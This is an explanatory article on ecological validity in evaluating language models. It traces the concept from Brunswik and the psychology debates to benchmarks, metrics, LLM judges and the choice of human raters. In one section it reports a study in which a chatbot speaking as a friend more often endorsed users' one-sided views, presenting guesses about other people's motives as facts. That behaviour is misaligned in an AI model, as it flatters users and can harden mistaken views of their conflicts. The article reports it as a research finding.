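# Ecological validity in language model evaluation: realistic raters, metrics and test items

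## What is ecological validity?

Ecological validity is the extent to which a test's results hold in the situations people use them to draw conclusions about. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether laboratory findings carry over to daily life. It now also appears in debates about how to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

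Researchers often test a language model through its API, the programming interface through which other software sends it text, but most people use the model in a chat app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two by sending identical prompts both ways to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps. For OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Thinking, the drop reached 19 points on WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the model must work out which person or thing a blank refers to. On BBQ, a test for social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). The companies generally don't reveal which exact version of a model answers in the app, so part of the gap may come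 from a difference in the model rather than the interface, but the cause matters little to someone who chose an app because of its published score.

### The vocabulary of testing

WinoGrande and BBQ are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items together with a metric. A test item is one question, prompt or task. The metric is the rule that turns the model's output into a score, and for multiple-choice questions it can be as simple as the share of right answers. A summary or a letter has no single right answer, so researchers often use raters, people who judge the output. A rater may be a crowd worker, an expert in the subject or somebody who uses the model. Since raters are slow and expensive, many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge to grade the free-form answers in one of their nine benchmarks.

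A construct is the quality that a test is supposed to measure, such as bias, reasoning or usefulness. No one can measure a construct directly, so a test's score may not track it. Psychologists met this problem early, with traits such as personality, and they use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the construct that its makers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language model benchmarks, treats the question of construct validity as especially pressing for abstract abilities like reasoning, where researchers disagree about what a high score is evidence of.

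### Bananas, rats and the sampling of situations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a narrower meaning than the modern one. Animals and people cannot directly perceive most of what they care about, so they rely on cues. As Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Brunswik used the term for a correlation coefficient that measures how closely a cue goes together with the thing it signals. The colour of a banana has high ecological validity as a cue to ripeness, because yellow bananas tend to be ripe and green ones tend not to be. A sticker on the peel has an ecological validity of about zero, since ripe and unripe bananas are equally likely to carry one.

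The number depends on the environment as well as the cue. If one shop put stickers only on ripe fruit, the sticker would become an excellent cue to ripeness in that shop but stay useless everywhere else. An experimenter studying how well people judge ripeness therefore has to choose carefully which bananas, from which shops, to include.

This is the concern behind Brunswik's other idea, representative design, which is a rule for choosing the conditions of an experiment. Under this rule, as Hammond (1998) states it in *Representative Design*, researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists had long applied the rule to people, choosing their participants with care, but ignored it for situations. Brunswik called this a double standard. Hammond's example is research on how accurately we judge other people's traits. A typical study recruited between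 50 and several hundred judges but too often gave them only one person to judge. Such a study supports a conclusion about how people in general see that one person, but researchers reported the results as showing how well people judge others.

Sampling situations is harder than sampling people, partly because researchers need some idea of how situations vary. Brunswik's own demonstration used rats. The mazes of the 1930s always rewarded one path and never the other, while in nature, he pointed out, a cue or a route is usually right only some of the time. In a 1939 experiment he made the reward probabilistic and found a threshold at which the uncertainty affected what the rats learned. Experimenters who wanted to generalise to animals outside the standard maze therefore could not safely ignore the certainty of its reward, although it did not matter for this purpose whether the maze looked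 like a burrow.

### How the meaning drifted

Few people now use the term in Brunswik's sense. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne with adapting it to the question of whether experimental findings generalise beyond the laboratory. The new sense spread with a dispute over how to study memory, which Kvavilashvili and Ellis (2004) recount in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*. In a 1978 conference address, Ulric Neisser complained that memory experiments lacked ecological validity because they took place in artificial settings and used materials, such as lists of unrelated words, that people rarely have to remember in daily life. Many researchers came to use the phrase for any study that resembled "the real world".

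Hammond, who had spent much of his career on Brunswik's ideas, was scathing about this. He complained that people had taken the name of the cue correlation and attached it to a loose version of representative design. His more serious objection was that the "real world" is "an absurd concept". Nobody has listed its properties, so nobody can check a claim that an experiment resembles it.

Holleman and colleagues make the same objection, and find it in a dispute from the turn of the twentieth century. Edward Thorndike had studied how hungry cats learn to escape from a box by pushing a latch. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures cannot be expected to act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had not pointed to any concrete fault in the boxes: "He simply names them unnatural." Mills may well have been right about the cats, but he had not said which natural behaviour he meant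 or how the box would distort it, so Thorndike had nothing to test.

The term is still used vaguely. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, looked at 118 publications of the engineering society IEEE with "ecological validity" in their title or abstract. In 44 of them the phrase never appeared in the body of the paper, and another 37 used it without defining it. Only four used it in Brunswik's sense. Pinson and colleagues would drop the term because it conflates making a test more lifelike, which is a method, with getting results that generalise, which is an outcome and has to be checked separately. They propose "mundane realism" for the first and "external validity" for the second.

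That distinction is worth keeping, whatever the two parts are called, because results from very artificial tests sometimes hold elsewhere. Kvavilashvili and Ellis describe an 1897 experiment in which people memorised nonsense syllables. Those who spread 24 repetitions over twelve days recalled three times as much as those who packed them into three days. Later researchers found broadly the same advantage for spaced practice in classrooms and among postal workers learning to type postcodes. The finding therefore had high ecological validity in the modern sense, even though the syllables resembled nothing in ordinary life.

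Defenders of the term have two replies. Kihlstrom holds that both uses are legitimate, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment itself. This connects the modern sense to the original one, but it does little to help a reader understand any of those 37 undefined uses. The entry on ecological validity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that ideas evolve and that a change of meaning is not a fault in itself. It concedes that researchers often use the phrase as a checkbox for their own work or to attack other people's, and recommends that they say on which dimensions they are judging a study. That seems fair, because Hammond and Holleman et al. object mostly to the unstated comparison. A critic who names the situation and says how a test differs from it has met most of their objection.

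### Schmuckler's three dimensions

The dimensions of ecological validity that later writers cite most come from a 2001 paper by the psychologist Mark Schmuckler. They are the study's setting, the stimuli that participants encounter, and the response that the researcher records. The encyclopedia illustrates them with a study of aggression among children. The setting could be free play in a school yard, the stimulus could be the exchange that leads up to a blow, and the response could be the blow itself.

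A study can do well on one dimension and badly on the others. Suppose the researcher films real quarrels in the yard, shows the film to children in a laboratory, and asks them to mark on a scale how angry they feel. The stimuli are still fairly realistic, but the setting is artificial, and a mark on a scale is a poor substitute for a real response such as a shove.

Holleman and colleagues doubt that a study's ratings on these dimensions can be added into a total score, as some researchers have implied by placing each dimension on a scale from artificial to natural, or from simple to complex. Their reason is that what counts as simple or natural depends on who is looking and why. The right setting also depends on the research question. They cite the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who noted that a strange laboratory tends to make young children more anxious. That spoils a study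 of how children behave at home, but the same laboratory may suit a study of how they behave in a strange place.

Wang and colleagues, who take their framework from Schmuckler, changed the setting but used the same test items and scoring for the app and the API. They also tried to recreate the app's setting in the API by adding publicly circulated versions of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chat app puts before whatever the user types. This made the API's answers vary from run to run about as much as the app's did, but the average difference in accuracy barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4 (counting gaps in either direction, for the five systems whose prompts were available). Something else about the setting, or an undisclosed difference between the models, was responsible, and outsiders cannot find out which.

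### Neighbouring kinds of validity

Three kinds of validity are easy to confuse, but an example can show how they differ. Suppose a company wants a model that summarises long email threads for its staff.

A company might start with a metric that counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. A model could score well by reusing the right words while leaving out the one request the reader had to answer. If the company treats the score as a measure of usefulness, the test has poor construct validity.

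External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the context that produced it, such as with other people, tasks or settings. If the model that performs best on news articles also performs best on court judgments, its lead has some external validity. Ecological validity is the extent to which a result holds in one particular context, the one where people actually use the model. Here, that means staff who read summaries of their own threads and then have to reply.

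Researchers disagree about how much ecological validity differs from external validity. Kvavilashvili and Ellis think the difference is very small and question whether psychology needed the term "ecological validity". De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, treat ecological validity as a special case of external validity that concerns naturally occurring situations. The distinction is useful in evaluating language models because a model's lead can repeat across a dozen benchmarks, which is evidence that the lead generalises, without anyone having examined a situation in which people use the model.

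### From psychology to language models

Before ChatGPT, de Vries and colleagues wrote about systems that let people use ordinary language to search a database, book a table or direct a robot. Researchers needed large amounts of data and had found cheap ways to get it. De Vries and colleagues sort these shortcuts into five kinds: computer-generated language, artificial tasks such as guessing games, data from people who would never use the system, scripts that suggest wording to users, and exchanges that stop after a single question. The scripts visibly affected what people wrote. One participant, told to look for a restaurant serving Chinese food in the south, typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would presumably have asked for a Chinese restaurant.

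The most telling example from de Vries and colleagues is a pair of datasets of questions about photographs. One stated motive for the VQA benchmark was to help visually impaired people, but its more than 750,000 questions came from sighted crowd workers who were asked to "stump" a smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people about pictures they had taken with their own phones. These questions were often conversational or incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the image. Many had no answer because the picture was too poor. VQA-type models struggled with the VizWiz questions, especially those that required reading text. Because realistic data was expensive, de Vries and colleagues suggested starting with small realistic test sets and keeping the training data artificial for now.

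The complaint persists even though newer systems have replaced the ones that prompted it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still finds that many standard benchmarks bear little resemblance to the messy, ambiguous work of professionals, though it considers GDPval, a newer benchmark of economically valuable tasks, a step forward.

Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, apply Schmuckler's dimensions to language model evaluation, covering both human ratings and benchmarks. They worry that one general-purpose model now supports many applications whose users need different things, so a single score is used to judge the model for all of them. Context realism is how closely the task and setting of an evaluation resemble the situation of use. Stimulus realism is how well the test items represent what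 people would encounter in that situation.

The remaining dimension, response, changes somewhat between psychology and model evaluation. In a psychology experiment, the response is what the participant does. When a model is tested, the response that matters is still a human one: how people would react to the output and what they need from it. Response realism is therefore how well the questions put to raters, or the metric, capture what matters to the people concerned. In Liao and Xiao's example, a model summarises earlier messages so that somebody can write the next one. That person needs, among other things, a summary they can act on, and a rater who knows nothing about the reply to be written may be unable to judge whether they have one.

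Liao and Xiao replace "the real world" with the use case, a kind of situation in which people use a model for some purpose. This goes much of the way towards what Hammond asked for, because researchers can study a use case and list what varies in it. Liao and Xiao say that how finely to divide use cases needs further research. For example, summarising messages for a manager who follows every thread and for a colleague just back from a month's leave could be one use case or two, depending on whether the two readers need different things from a summary.

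## What does realism require of a rating study and of a benchmark?

Once evaluators have named a use case, they can compare a test with it. What realism requires then depends on whether the test is a rating study or a benchmark. A rating study depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they know about the situation. A benchmark usually runs without people, so its makers have to build what they know about users into the task, the metric and the items beforehand. Liao and Xiao cross the three dimensions with these two instruments, which gives a grid of six requirements.

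| Dimension | Rating study | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Raters know the use case, and the study places them in it | The task reflects the use case |
| Response | The questions ask about what matters to people in the use case | The metric rewards what those people value |
| Stimuli | Raters see outputs for representative inputs | The test items cover what people would meet in the use case |

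In the example of the company that wants a model to summarise email threads for its staff, a crowd worker who reads a thread between strangers doesn't know who manages whom or which project is late. In a rating study, researchers can supply some of this context by giving the rater a role, such as a project lead who has been away for a week and has to answer the last message. The equivalent in a benchmark is to have the model write a summary for that project lead rather than a general summary.

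The response row concerns what the test measures about the output. Raters might judge whether a summary is fluent, while staff with an inbox to clear probably care more about whether they can reply without opening the thread. People other than the user can also have a stake. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) reviewed 122 studies of chatbots that help with a particular job, with a focus on customer service. They separate measures of the system's output from measures of the system in context, such as whether customers completed their task and how they experienced the conversation. They also cite evidence that customers blame the company more than the chatbot when things go badly. The company therefore has reason to care about civility, which a count of resolved queries leaves out. This row is hard to fill in because researchers often disagree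 about what to call a quality, and may use one name for several qualities.

Rating studies and benchmarks both need realistic inputs, but they differ in how many they can include. A rater needs minutes to read a long thread and its summary, so a rating study can usually include only a small set of inputs, and a few odd threads can shift its result. A benchmark can hold thousands of items, but the extra items add little if they all come from one source chosen for convenience.

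A test can meet the requirement in one row and miss it in another, as coding benchmarks show. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine benchmarks that appear in the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One of them, SWE-bench Multilingual, takes its 300 tasks from real problems reported in open-source software projects. Its items are therefore close to what programmers meet, but its metric is only the share of solutions that pass automated tests. Project maintainers also care whether a change follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. In another of the nine, FrontierCode, maintainers wrote both the 150 tasks and the criteria for judging the solutions. One of its two scores covers the quality of the tests that the model writes, whether it sticks to the task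 and whether it follows conventions, and falls to zero if the solution fails any criterion that would block acceptance. This score is much closer to what a maintainer wants. However, an LLM judge applies some of the criteria, and Berndt and colleagues point out that someone still has to check whether such scores track the quality of the code.

### From a generic benchmark to a field study

In Liao and Xiao's example of summarising messages, a summary should cover the important points, be easy to understand, and be actionable, meaning that the reader can act on it. Their methods range from a generic benchmark to a field study. Applying these methods to the example, with some invented detail, illustrates what each can show about the three qualities.

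A generic benchmark might score summaries of news articles by their word overlap with reference summaries. The score gives some indication of coverage but very little indication of how easy the summaries are to understand. It can't measure actionability, because readers don't have to do anything after reading a news article.

The next step is a benchmark built for the use case. Its items are message threads, each with a list of the points a person would need in order to reply. The share of those points that appears in the summary is a much better measure of coverage. The benchmark still can't measure actionability directly, only through a proxy such as asking a second model to write the reply from the summary alone.

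In a rating study, people can say directly whether a summary is easy to understand, but they can only guess how actionable it is. Giving them a role and a message to answer makes that guess better informed. A laboratory study also has participants write the reply, so researchers can record how long it takes, how often participants go back to the thread, and whether the reply answers what the sender asked.

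In a field study, staff use the summaries on their own threads for several weeks. This brings in circumstances that a laboratory script would probably omit, such as readers who half remember the thread or who stop checking the summaries after a few good ones. A field study gives the most direct evidence about actionability, but coverage is harder to measure than in the benchmark because nobody has listed the important points in these private threads. Two models may also look different only because their users received different mail.

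Few teams could run a field study for every new version of a model. Liao and Xiao propose using realistic methods first to inform cheaper ones and then to validate them. In the email example, suppose a field study of four models finds that people mostly reopen a thread when the summary has left out a deadline or a request. The evaluators can then build a metric that counts deadlines and requests, and check whether it ranks the four models in the same order as the field study did. If it does, they have some reason to rely on the metric for routine work until the models or the users change substantially.

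Benchmarks sometimes fail such checks. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares benchmarks for models that take spoken input with the preferences of people who used the models interactively. No benchmark's ranking had a correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.33 with the users' ranking. At that level, a benchmark would agree with users about which of two randomly chosen models is better about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Of twenty datasets, only two had a significantly positive correlation with users' preferences.

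In tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested this setup by putting people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in the customer's place. Each participant worked through four tasks from a pool of 18 with an agent based on GPT-4o. The study found that the simulated customers were unreliable stand-ins for the human ones. The participants were still told what to request, so a test with people who had problems of their own would be more realistic.

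Poor agreement with a field study doesn't always mean that the less realistic method is at fault. If the field study has thirty users and four models, chance could easily reorder two models that are close together, and a sound benchmark would then appear to fail. The more realistic method needs enough data to give reliable results before other methods are judged against it. Good agreement in one setting also doesn't validate a metric for another, so a metric that matches a field study of email summaries would still need to be tested on summaries for hospital staff.

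### Splitting the gap into parts

When a model does worse in use than on a test, evaluators may want to know which kind of missing realism is responsible. In the illustration below, which uses invented numbers and is not a published method, the evaluators start from the benchmark and make one thing realistic at a time. Every score is the share of summaries that pass, so one score can be subtracted from another.

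| What the evaluators change | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: made-up threads, a standalone task, and a pass for including the listed points | 0.90 | |
| Items: real threads replace the made-up ones | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Context: the model now works inside the company's email program | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Value: a summary passes only if the reader could reply from it | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The three drops add up to the total gap of 0.45. They have to, because each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

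(0.90 − 0.80) + (0.80 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.90 − 0.45

A company that saw only the first figure would expect nine useful summaries in ten and get fewer than five. Replacing the made-up threads with real ones would make the benchmark 0.10 more accurate, but the largest drop comes from the email program, which a better set of threads can't reproduce.

The size of each part depends on the order in which the evaluators make the changes. Suppose the email program shows the model only the last few messages of a long thread. A model that never sees a request will leave it out whether the messages are tidy or messy. If the evaluators had changed the context first, the score on the made-up threads might have fallen from 0.90 to 0.65, and switching to real threads would then have lowered it only to 0.60. Context would account for 0.25 of the drop and items for 0.05. The total is still 0.30, and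 neither order gives a more correct split.

One remedy is to average the split over the possible orders. For the two orders here, this attributes 0.075 to items and 0.225 to context. With three changes there are six orders, and averaging over all of them gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. Evaluators would then need a score for each of the eight combinations of real and artificial conditions, which most lack the resources to collect. It is simpler to report the order along with the split.

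Gaps can also cancel out. Benchmark makers often pick difficult items so that models' scores will differ, and real items may be easier. A model could score 0.60 on the benchmark, 0.75 on real threads, 0.65 on real threads inside the email program, and 0.60 when a pass also requires a usable summary. The total gap is zero even though the benchmark's items, setting and pass criterion are all unrealistic. If the company later fixed the email program, the two scores would no longer match.

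Whether a gap matters depends on the decision. Suppose a second model scores 0.85 on the benchmark and 0.40 in use. Its gap is also 0.45, so the first model leads by 0.05 in both places. A company can then use the benchmark to choose between the two models, but not to decide whether either is good enough to use. When models have different gaps, their ranking may change, as it did for the two OpenAI models that swapped places on BBQ between the API and the app.

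### How often do evaluations meet the requirements?

The counts in *Measuring what Matters* come from human reviewers. The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read them and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

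Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a request in ordinary language into a working database query. 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as answering questions about what the people in an invented conversation believe. Most of the rest mixed types or used tasks that were partly real or representative, such as exam-style science questions.

To score responses, 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives credit only if the answer is identical to a stored one, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching can be realistic, since somebody who asks for the total of an invoice wants precisely the right number. But it can't assess a summary or a letter, so benchmark makers who prefer it have a reason to avoid such tasks. 17.1% of the benchmarks drew at least some test items at random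 from a defined set of possible tasks.

The review also reports that 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is the kind of check that Liao and Xiao ask for. The counts in the review's appendix suggest that this figure is too high. Reviewers recorded a comparison for 23 papers, or about 5%. For another 119 they chose the answer "The benchmark is itself realistic", and the reported percentage appears to combine the two groups. The size of the second group is also hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

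The reviewers' own disagreement may explain part of this. Two people independently assessed 46 of the papers and gave the same answer to 68% of the questions on average. They agreed least often, 31.7% of the time, about how realistic the task was. The review's formula for chance agreement implies that this question had five possible answers, so random guessing would have produced 20% agreement. They agreed almost as rarely about the sampling method. The share of benchmarks with complete real-world tasks is therefore a rough figure. The codebook gave the example of whether "a person would really use a model in this way", and two experts can easily have different people in mind. Hammond had the same trouble with the "real world". Naming a use case in the question would probably have helped.

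This corpus ends in 2024, so it misses most of the benchmarks now in use. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) used a language model to classify 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or updated a benchmark or similar resource. The table gives the share of papers with each feature in the first eight months of two years. A paper can have more than one feature.

| Feature | 2024 | 2026 |
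|---|---|---|
| Scores outputs against a reference or with a formula | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Uses an LLM judge | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Runs the output or checks what it did | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Uses human judges | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Gives the model feedback that depends on its actions | 9.5% | 28.2% |

In some ways these tests have moved closer to real use. More of them let the model act and react, and the share devoted to finance and business rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Running a program to see whether it works is also closer to what its user wants than comparing its text with a stored solution. But the intended users now judge the output less often.

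Wang confirmed that 99 of 100 sampled papers belonged in the collection but did not measure how accurately the model had classified their features. If the model had misclassified 5% of the papers in each year, and every error had exaggerated the change, the three rises in the table would shrink but remain. Such errors could account for the whole 5.1-percentage-point fall in human judging, so that finding needs support from other counts.

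LLM judging became more common both among benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, and among other benchmarks. Agent benchmarks also grew from 9.0% to 28.3% of the papers, which could have increased LLM judging because agents' work is often too open-ended for exact matching. However, Wang attributes only 0.56 points of the 14.5-point rise in LLM judging to this change in the mix, and 13.95 points to changes within each group. These figures average over the two possible orders of the calculation. The order hardly matters here, since one gives the mix about 0.1 points and the other about 1.0.

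The documentation for the benchmarks that AI companies cite for their newest models is not obviously clearer than average about what the benchmarks measure. Berndt and colleagues found enough information to analyse eight of their nine coding benchmarks, and only two of the eight came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to test. Seven used a pass rate, usually as the only main measure. Without a stated aim, readers cannot judge whether a pass rate is the right measure.

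A benchmark may also be realistic but represent work that few people do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples come from these fields.

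Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used several language models to extract details from 3,334 papers on text generation tasks such as dialogue and summarisation, published from 2020 to 2025. The share of papers using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Over the whole period, the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, which supports Wang's finding of a decline. Of the 679 papers with an LLM judge, 37.4% explicitly compared its verdicts with human ones. This is a weaker check than Liao and Xiao have in mind, because the human verdicts often come from third-party raters who had no use for the text.

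Yang and colleagues also manually checked 183 mentions of automatic metrics in 50 papers. Only 21% to 36% of the mentions, depending on which of two readers judged them, stated which quality the metric was meant to measure. When a paper reports a word-overlap score without saying what it is meant to measure, nobody can tell whether the authors took it as evidence of coverage, fluency or overall merit, or ask whether users care about that quality.

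Rating studies involve people from the start, but papers often don't explain how the ratings were set up. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people rated longer pieces of generated text. Nearly all the papers (98%) named the qualities that raters judged, but only about half gave any reason for choosing them, and about half included the guidelines that raters followed. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however thin, so these figures make the reporting look more thorough than it was. Actual practice may still have been better than the reporting, because some researchers will have briefed their raters carefully and left it out of the paper.

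The share of papers that include such studies is also falling. Figures from Mei and colleagues imply that at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the field's main venues, about 66% of papers on longer generated text included human evaluation in 2023 and 44% in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluation rose from 192 to 351, but the number without it grew much faster.

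Papers often leave it unclear how close their human raters were to the use case. Of the 284 papers, 29% gave no information about the raters' backgrounds. Of the rest, half used raters they described as experts in the subject, 31% used students, and 13% used their own authors.

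## Who should rate a model's output?

A subject expert, a student and one of a paper's own authors can all rate a model's output, but they know different things. Suppose three people rate a model's summary of an email thread about a building project. A professional editor notices that one sentence could mean either that the client approved the budget or that they only received it. A colleague on the project has no training as an editor, but knows that "the Friday thing" is a contract deadline and that a summary is useless without it. The person who asked for the summary had already read half the thread and only wanted to know what had changed since Tuesday.

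The editor has expert knowledge, the colleague knows the particular setting, and the person who asked for the summary has used it. Some people have more than one of these kinds of familiarity, as software maintainers do when they review code for their own project. But each of these raters still misses some things. The editor doesn't know about the deadline, and the user can't tell that it is missing because they relied on the summary instead of reading the rest of the thread.

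Researchers often recruit raters for one kind of knowledge and then ask them to judge every aspect of the output. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged model output. In 51 of them, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Only nine combined clinicians with other people, such as patients, caregivers or students. At least 47 of the 71 panels had five members or fewer, so one unusual rater could shift a result considerably.

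In some of these studies, clinicians judged how easy an answer was to understand or how empathetic it was. A cardiologist is well placed to say whether an answer about blood pressure tablets is correct, but someone who uses words like "hypertensive" every day is a poor judge of whether patients will understand them.

### What trained raters notice

Expertise matters most when a reply contains something that untrained readers tend to overlook. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked for such content in emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the roughly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours, which the researchers grouped into soothing, reframing and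 endorsing.

Soothing comforts the person, reframing offers another way to see what happened, and endorsing mostly means agreeing with the person's view of who was at fault and why. If someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday, "It makes sense that you're hurt" is soothing, while "She clearly doesn't care about you" is an endorsement because it presents a guess about the sister's motives as a fact. Endorsement can be appropriate, such as when someone has suffered an injustice, but it can also harden a mistaken view of a quarrel.

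GPT-5.6 soothed more when told to respond as a friend or a therapist than it did with no special instruction. It also endorsed more (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed less as a friend, but endorsed less (by 0.10 standard deviations) and reframed more as a therapist.

Chi and colleagues then had two people with clinical training code 60 of the replies. Separately, 94 American adults from an online recruitment platform coded 90 replies, including those 60. About three of these lay raters judged each reply, using a version of the same questions adapted for people without training.

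By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked, or 60%. With only 30 endorsements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 42% to 75%. Where both trained raters had found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time (the specificity). The lay raters therefore often missed endorsements but seldom saw ones that weren't there. They had the opposite problem with soothing, catching 86% of cases but also seeing it in 41% of the cases where both trained raters had found none.

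The lay raters also scored each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the replies with no persona. A company choosing a persona by these scores would treat the three options as interchangeable, even though in the full set of replies the friend presented guesses about people's motives or the future as facts 13 percentage points more often than the therapist.

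The lay raters weren't necessarily wrong about helpfulness, which is a separate question. A reply can seem helpful because it takes the writer's side. Chi and colleagues didn't follow any users, so their study can't show whether endorsement does harm. But a company with reason to worry about endorsement is unlikely to detect it from lay raters' helpfulness scores.

Crowd workers may also be short of time or subject knowledge. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by guiding a student towards an answer instead of supplying it. For the study, 468 crowd workers rated 900 replies. Each worker's agreement with the mean score of the other workers averaged 0.32, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. OpenAI's o3, used as an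 LLM judge, reached 0.58 with the workers' mean score.

Sturgeon and colleagues read some of the replies on which o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. They suspected that the workers knew too little about the subjects or had spent too little time on the task. But they had designed the scoring rules that o3 applied, so they weren't neutral. Still, they make a sensible recommendation that future studies use raters with relevant expertise, such as professional educators for the questions about learning.

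### Why experts disagree

The two trained raters in the emotional support study agreed closely about soothing, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and fairly well about reframing, at 0.69. They agreed least about endorsement, the behaviour that lay raters overlooked most often. Its kappa was only 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

This limits what the 60% figure can show, because the figure excludes every case the trained raters disagreed on. It measures only how often lay raters missed endorsements that two trained raters agreed on. The lay raters' average endorsement score also agreed with the trained raters' average about as well (0.41) as the trained raters agreed with each other. Averages contain less noise than individual ratings, so this comparison favors the lay raters. Even so, it is hard to argue that experts clearly see endorsement and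 other people don't.

Longer training doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses. Their inter-rater reliability, meaning how consistently different raters scored the same responses, was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to differences between the psychiatrists' clinical frameworks rather than to random error. For example, one psychiatrist might want a chatbot to refer a distressed person to a crisis line immediately, while another might want it to keep the person talking. Both views are defensible, so more detailed instructions wouldn't settle the disagreement. However, each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist's own ratings were. Some of the disagreement may have come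 from inconsistency in those ratings.

Experts sometimes change their minds. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved up or down by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they suggest that experts' scores can shift but don't reliably estimate how often.

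Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then tried to make a small language model imitate each expert's scoring. They first gave the model a description of the expert's background. Adding the criteria made the imitation more accurate for one expert, left it unchanged for another and made it worse for the remaining seven. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge that they can't easily put into words. But the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may instead have described how they thought they ought to score. The model may also have been bad at applying written rules.

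The model matched the experts' exact scores 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% of the time for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think this is because raters can judge some qualities from the proposal alone, while other qualities require outside knowledge or depend on the rater's values. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model matched the experts on it 34% of the time even though a proposal contains little information about how many people would buy the product.

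How evaluators should handle disagreement between experts depends on its source, which they can find by having each expert rate some outputs twice, a few weeks apart. If the experts contradict themselves, averaging more ratings will help. If each expert is consistent but they differ from one another, an average can hide a choice between their approaches. Suppose one psychiatrist always gives a 5 to replies that keep the person talking and another always gives them a 1. The average of 3 makes the replies look mediocre, though neither psychiatrist thinks they are. It is better to report the two sets of scores separately, so that whoever is responsible for the chatbot can decide which approach it should take.

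### How many outsiders does a reliable score need?

Many evaluations rely on third-party raters, who judge conversations they took no part in. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, tested how well such raters agree. They used ratings from the 117 of 124 recruits who passed their quality checks. The raters read 200 written conversations about which film to watch and scored them on 18 qualities, including accuracy, satisfaction, trust and humanness. Each conversation received about five ratings for each quality.

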